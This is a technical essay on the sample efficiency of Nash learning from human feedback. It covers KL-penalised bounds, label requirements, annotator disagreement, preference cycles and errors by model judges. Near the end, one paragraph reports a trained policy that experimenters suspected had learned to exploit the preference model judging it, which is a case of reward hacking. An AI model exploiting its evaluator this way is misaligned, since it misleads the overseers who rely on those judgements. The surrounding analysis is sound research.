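The factor η + η³ is far smaller than the exponential factors in the online bounds for greedy sampling, but it is still about 1,000 for η = 10 and a million for η = 100. (Zhang and colleagues use payoffs from −1 to 1, so the same η means a weaker penalty relative to the payoffs than it would with win probabilities.) Ignoring constants and assuming the same C, the new bound requires fewer labels than the pessimistic one only if Δ is below 1/(η + η³), or about 0.001 for η = 10. To approach the unpenalised von Neumann winner,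 η has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the new bound then grows as 1/ε⁴, while the pessimistic bound grows as 1/ε².

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* had already reported a rate of 1/Δ without pessimism in October 2025, under the weaker assumption that the data cover a single policy. The penalty keeps all candidate equilibria close to the reference policy, so data that cover one of them also cover the others, although less well by a factor that can be exponential in η. The result doesn't contradict the example with the missing challenger, because the penalised game allows only responses that the reference policy can produce, which excludes C if the reference policy never gives it.

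The penalty also makes rare challengers less important. Suppose both responses in each labelled pair come from the reference policy. A response that appears in 1% of the pairs then has a probability of about 0.5%. In the game with win probabilities and λ = 0.1, an opponent that always gives this response incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 200, or 0.53. That is more than the 0.5 it could gain by winning every comparison instead of half of them. The penalised equilibrium can therefore lose badly to such a response, and so can a policy with a small shortfall in the penalised game.

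Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the approach to games with H steps, such as conversations with several turns. Their method, ROSE, starts from the last step and works backwards. At each step it fits the expected future payoff by least squares and solves the penalised game. Under unilateral coverage, they report a combined shortfall of order

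(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C ln(N/δ)/n,

where N is now the number of candidate payoff functions. A second method, SOS-MD, replaces the exact equilibria with self-play.

However, the theorem has a side condition that is equivalent to

η + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²),

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any option. The right side is at most 0.25. If the reference policy ever chooses at random between two options, α is at most 1/2 and ln(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails. If it never does, the penalty forces the learned policy to equal the reference policy. As printed, the theorem therefore applies to no game in which there is anything to learn. The one-step theorem of Zhang and colleagues has no such condition, so a better proof may be able to remove it.

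Neither paper gives a matching lower bound on the number of labels, which leaves open whether the factor η³ is necessary. Both cite Cui and Du's proof that unilateral coverage is necessary, but that proof concerns games without a penalty.

Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak to protect a learner from poor coverage. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise text with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard reward-based method with a KL penalty, and with χPO, their variant of DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a), while the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline and χPO won 56.5%. With a weight of 0.005 and four passes, DPO won 0.5% and χPO won 51.6%. These results are consistent with the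 theory for games, in which the guarantees without pessimism deteriorate quickly as the penalty weakens.

A version of χPO for general preferences has the unpenalised von Neumann winner as its target. For any limit C on the chi-squared divergence from the data policy, the error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is of order C/√n and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the difference between the margin that the best challenger overall can win and the margin that the best challenger within the limit can win. If an important challenger is missing from the data, the second term remains however many labels the dataset contains.

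## From the bounds to numbers of human comparisons

Suppose a developer has K = 10 candidate responses to one prompt and wants a mixture that no response beats by more than 55 to 45, a tolerance of ε = 0.1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a learner that adapts its choices needs on the order of K/ε² = 1,000 duels, and one that estimates every pair needs K²/ε² = 10,000. With the constants from the proofs, the guarantees require 67,000 duels for estimating every pair and 640,000 for sparring with Exp3.P, so 1,000 is optimistic.

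### The cost of treating each prompt separately

If a person takes a minute to read two responses and pick one, 1,000 duels take about 17 hours. Doing this for 10,000 prompts would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, and the results would not help with a new prompt.

A winner with a small support would reduce the number of comparisons only a little. In the search-ranking study by Dudík and colleagues, nearly every winner had a support of one or three options. If the winner among ten responses mixed three of them, the main term in the bounds that depend on the support would fall from 1,000 to about 300, but the learner would still have to rule out the other seven. The study is also weaker evidence than its million or more matrices suggest, because they all come from the same 136 rankers and reuse the same 9,180 pairwise margins.

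The learner therefore has to generalise, using duels on some prompts to predict how responses to other prompts would compare. Comparing policies that are already fixed is much easier. Each duel between two fixed policies can use a new prompt, and 738 duels estimate their average margin to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many prompts there are. Checking one trained model against 13 rivals takes about 1,100 duels per rival, or 14,500 in all. But this covers only those 13 rivals, while a von Neumann winner has to at least tie on average with every policy, including ones nobody has trained yet.

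### Why class size gives no usable number

The theory of Nash learning handles generalisation by assuming that the true preference function is one of N candidates, so the number of comparisons needed depends on ln N. For a neural network, the obvious way to count candidates is to count the possible settings of its parameters. A preference model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion settings, so ln N is about 89 billion.

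The earlier bound for a fixed dataset was 32 C ln(N/δ)/Δ², where C measures coverage and Δ is the shortfall in win probability. A shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of 0.1. At that shortfall, even with C = 1, the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ labels, or about 140,000 from every person alive. With the same values of C and Δ, 100,000 labels would be enough for a class of only about 120 candidate functions.

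These are upper bounds, and developers train useful preference models on far less data. Most parameter settings produce nonsense, and training starts from a language model already trained on a lot of text. A realistic bound would count only the preference functions that training could plausibly reach and that differ in ways that matter, but the theorems don't provide that count.

Developers instead test the preference model on comparisons left out of its training data. They usually measure accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the right favourite, but an equilibrium also depends on the margins. In the cycle where B leads A by 0.02, suppose a model predicts the right favourite in all three pairs but gives each a margin of 0.4. Its equilibrium gives each option a probability of 1/3, and A beats that mixture by 0.127, which is more than the tolerance of 0.1.

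### How many comparisons the experiments used

The first Nash-learning experiment trained models to summarise text. Its 3-billion-parameter preference model learned from 92,820 human comparisons of summaries and was about 78% accurate on a test set of high-confidence comparisons. A reward model of the same size, trained on the same comparisons, was about 76% accurate.

People had no further part in the experiment. The preference model supplied the payoffs for 10,000 training steps. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared 14 trained models with each other, judging 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models. One version of Nash-MD beat all the others, and its narrowest win was 53 to 47.

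PaLM 2's judgements also contained a cycle among three of the other models, with splits of 51.1 to 48.9, 50.1 to 49.9 and 50.1 to 49.9. Each percentage has an uncertainty of up to 2.3 points, so noise could easily have produced this cycle. The cycle didn't affect which model came first.

The three-round experiment in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* also used a preference model as the judge in training and testing. In both experiments, the number of human comparisons is therefore far smaller than the number of judgements the learner used.

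Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual labels in two other collections of human preferences. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five labels each. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions. The last column of the table shows how many prompts each collection could cover at 1,000 duels per prompt.

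| Collection | Human labels | Prompts at 1,000 duels each |
|---|---|---|
| First Nash-learning experiment | 92,820 | 93 |
| MultiPref | 40,000 | 40 |
| HelpSteer2 | 36,000 to 60,000 | 36 to 60 |
| Jahan and colleagues | 1.3 million | 1,300 |

The largest collection has about four comparisons for each of its 300,000 questions. Many of these comparisons come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. Such a comparison shows which answer was more popular with voters, but it isn't a duel judged by a randomly chosen person.

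### How often people split evenly

Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. These figures don't measure how often two responses are nearly tied.

With four labels per pair, people often disagree even when one response is a clear favourite. If 80% of people prefer one response, four random people will disagree 59% of the time. If people split exactly evenly, all four will still agree one time in eight. Ignoring ties, we would expect a disagreement rate of 39% if every pair split 88 to 12, with no near-ties, or if 45% of pairs split exactly evenly and everyone agreed on the rest.

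Estimating one pair's margin to within 0.1 takes 738 labels, so MultiPref's 40,000 labels would cover only 54 pairs. Spreading labels over many pairs makes sense for training a model that generalises, but it leaves the share of near-ties unknown.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is real and would remain even if they were more careful. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors examined samples of the disputed pairs and attributed most disagreements to differences in taste or to unclear prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

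### How often preferences run in cycles

Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 can show how often people's preferences form cycles, because each example contains only two responses and a cycle needs at least three. Measuring this would be feasible. With three responses per prompt, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 60 labels for each of the three pairs of responses are enough to detect a cycle in which every margin is at least 0.4. That is 180 labels per prompt, so 40,000 labels would cover about 220 prompts.

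With only one label per pair, noise alone produces many cycles. Suppose people have a consistent order among three responses, and each pair splits p to 1 − p in favour of the better one. The three labels form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% for 90:10 splits, 21% for 70:30 splits, and 25% if every label is a coin toss. Even with a majority vote over five labels per pair, 70:30 splits would produce apparent cycles in about 14% of triples.

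Most measurements of cyclic preferences over language-model responses use models as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had model judges compare responses from three models at a time on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They showed each judge every pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were cyclic or otherwise inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest for three models of similar quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to what coin tosses would give.

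*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that some methods of judging produce many cycles and others hardly any, and that GPT-4o produces them less often than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Cycles on single prompts can disappear when preferences are averaged over prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three, and found no cycle in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences. A developer choosing only among those models would therefore have a single best one according to this judge. A few cycles appeared when they put the responses in random order and asked the judge only once. Cycles on single prompts still matter, though, because Nash learning can also train a policy that picks a different kind of response for each prompt.

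Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether these cycles are just noise by asking seven open-weight models the same questions many times. They used four sets of 50 items, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each set in both orders and with four different wordings. The inconsistencies were larger than sampling noise could explain, even when the order and wording stayed fixed.

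Their test rejects strong stochastic transitivity, which preferences can violate without forming a cycle. But they also give an example of a cycle. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete. The items were not responses to prompts, so we can't use these results to estimate how often cycles occur in Nash learning.

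There is also a theoretical argument that cycles should be common. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume that at least three labellers rank n responses at random, with better responses more likely to rank highly. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. Their second result is more relevant here, because a cycle among poor responses doesn't affect the winner. They show that the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero, at a rate of roughly 1/√n with three labellers and 1/n with many.

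The model limits how much better one response can be than another, so a long list contains many responses of similar quality. In the special case where all rankings are equally likely, the margins between responses come only from which labellers happen to be selected. With 1,000 labellers, a typical margin is about 0.03. Ten such responses may well have no Condorcet winner, but almost any choice is a 0.1-approximate winner. The theorem therefore shows that exact winners will often be mixtures, but not that a developer would lose much by choosing a single response.

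### Errors that more labels don't remove

If all of a judge's margins are within b of people's true margins, the exact winner of the judge's game is a b-approximate winner of the real one. The proof is the same as for estimated margins. Holding more duels reduces the sampling error but not the judge's systematic errors. If b is 0.2, raising the number of labels for a pair from 738 to 73,800 reduces the sampling error from 0.1 to 0.01, so the limit on the total error falls only from 0.3 to 0.21.

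The error can be large on pairs that are close. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, on pairs that most annotators called a tie. On average, the model gave the option it scored higher a 76% chance of winning. If people split evenly on these pairs, the model's margins are off by about 0.5.

Part of the problem is that developers often train on the majority's choice, which gives a 3-to-1 vote and a unanimous one the same label. Training a smaller reward model on every individual label reduced its average on the same kind of pair from 66% to 58%. Keeping the separate labels requires no additional human comparisons.

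A false cycle can also do harm. Suppose people prefer A to both B and C by a margin of 0.4, but the judge's preferences form a cycle with equal margins. A learner that finds the judge's equilibrium exactly will give each response a probability of 1/3, and people will prefer A to that mixture by 63 to 37.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, combined eight language models by majority vote. The panel matched only about half of the human labels ("A", "B" or "tie") and did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

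The summarisation experiment may contain an example of a learner exploiting its judge. One policy was trained specifically to beat the reference model. When PaLM 2 compared the outputs, this policy beat the reference model 94% of the time, less often than the self-play policy (98%) or the reward-trained one (99%). It also lost to the reward-trained policy by 85 to 15. The experimenters suspected that it had learned to exploit the preference model used in training, in which case more labels from that model would not have helped.

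### Does it matter who wins a near-tie?

Whether near-ties increase the number of duels needed for Nash learning depends on the goal. If the goal is a policy to which people rarely prefer an alternative, an ε-approximate winner is enough. In the cycle where B leads A by 0.02, A alone is a 0.02-approximate winner, so using 18,400 duels to establish that the exact winner also includes B and C would improve the worst result by at most one percentage point. For this goal, near-ties require no extra duels, and people have little reason to care how a learner resolves them.

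The opposing view is that the choice of responses matters in itself. Liu and colleagues argue that always giving the same response suppresses minority preferences, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, the equilibrium without a penalty mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. On this view, a learner that outputs only A in the example makes a real mistake, because it leaves out B, which 51 of the 100 people prefer to A.

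But identifying the von Neumann winner exactly is a poor way to protect minorities. With only two responses, the winner gives all its probability to the one that 51% of people prefer and none to the one that 49% prefer. With three, changing the minds of two people in a hundred can turn an almost even mixture of A and B into A alone. The winner mixes responses because the majorities form a cycle, and the size of a minority has little effect on whether it does.

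A developer who wants to represent minorities could do so directly, for example by giving each of two responses a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. These probabilities barely change when the split moves from 51:49 to 49:51. Estimating the share to within five percentage points takes 738 labels, the same number as estimating the margin to within 0.1, and a near-tie doesn't increase that number.

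Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average in the Nash-learning game with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Their method's error still shrinks as 1/n with n labels, as in the ordinary penalised game, but the constants grow as the developer becomes more averse to risk.

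Rarity is one possible source of such constants. If a group makes up a tenth of the prompts, measuring a margin within it takes a random sample ten times as large as it would if every prompt came from that group, whether or not the group's preferences are close. The same scaling applies to a rare challenger.

The choice between nearly tied responses matters most when safety is at stake. Concerns about safety played a part in 16% of the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and their co-authors classified in MultiPref. If half of the annotators prefer a response that gives dangerous instructions and half prefer a refusal, the two responses tie, but their consequences are very different. Another 18,000 duels would only show which one is slightly more popular. A developer who cares about the consequences has to choose another way, such as by a rule that excludes the dangerous response before the comparisons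 begin.
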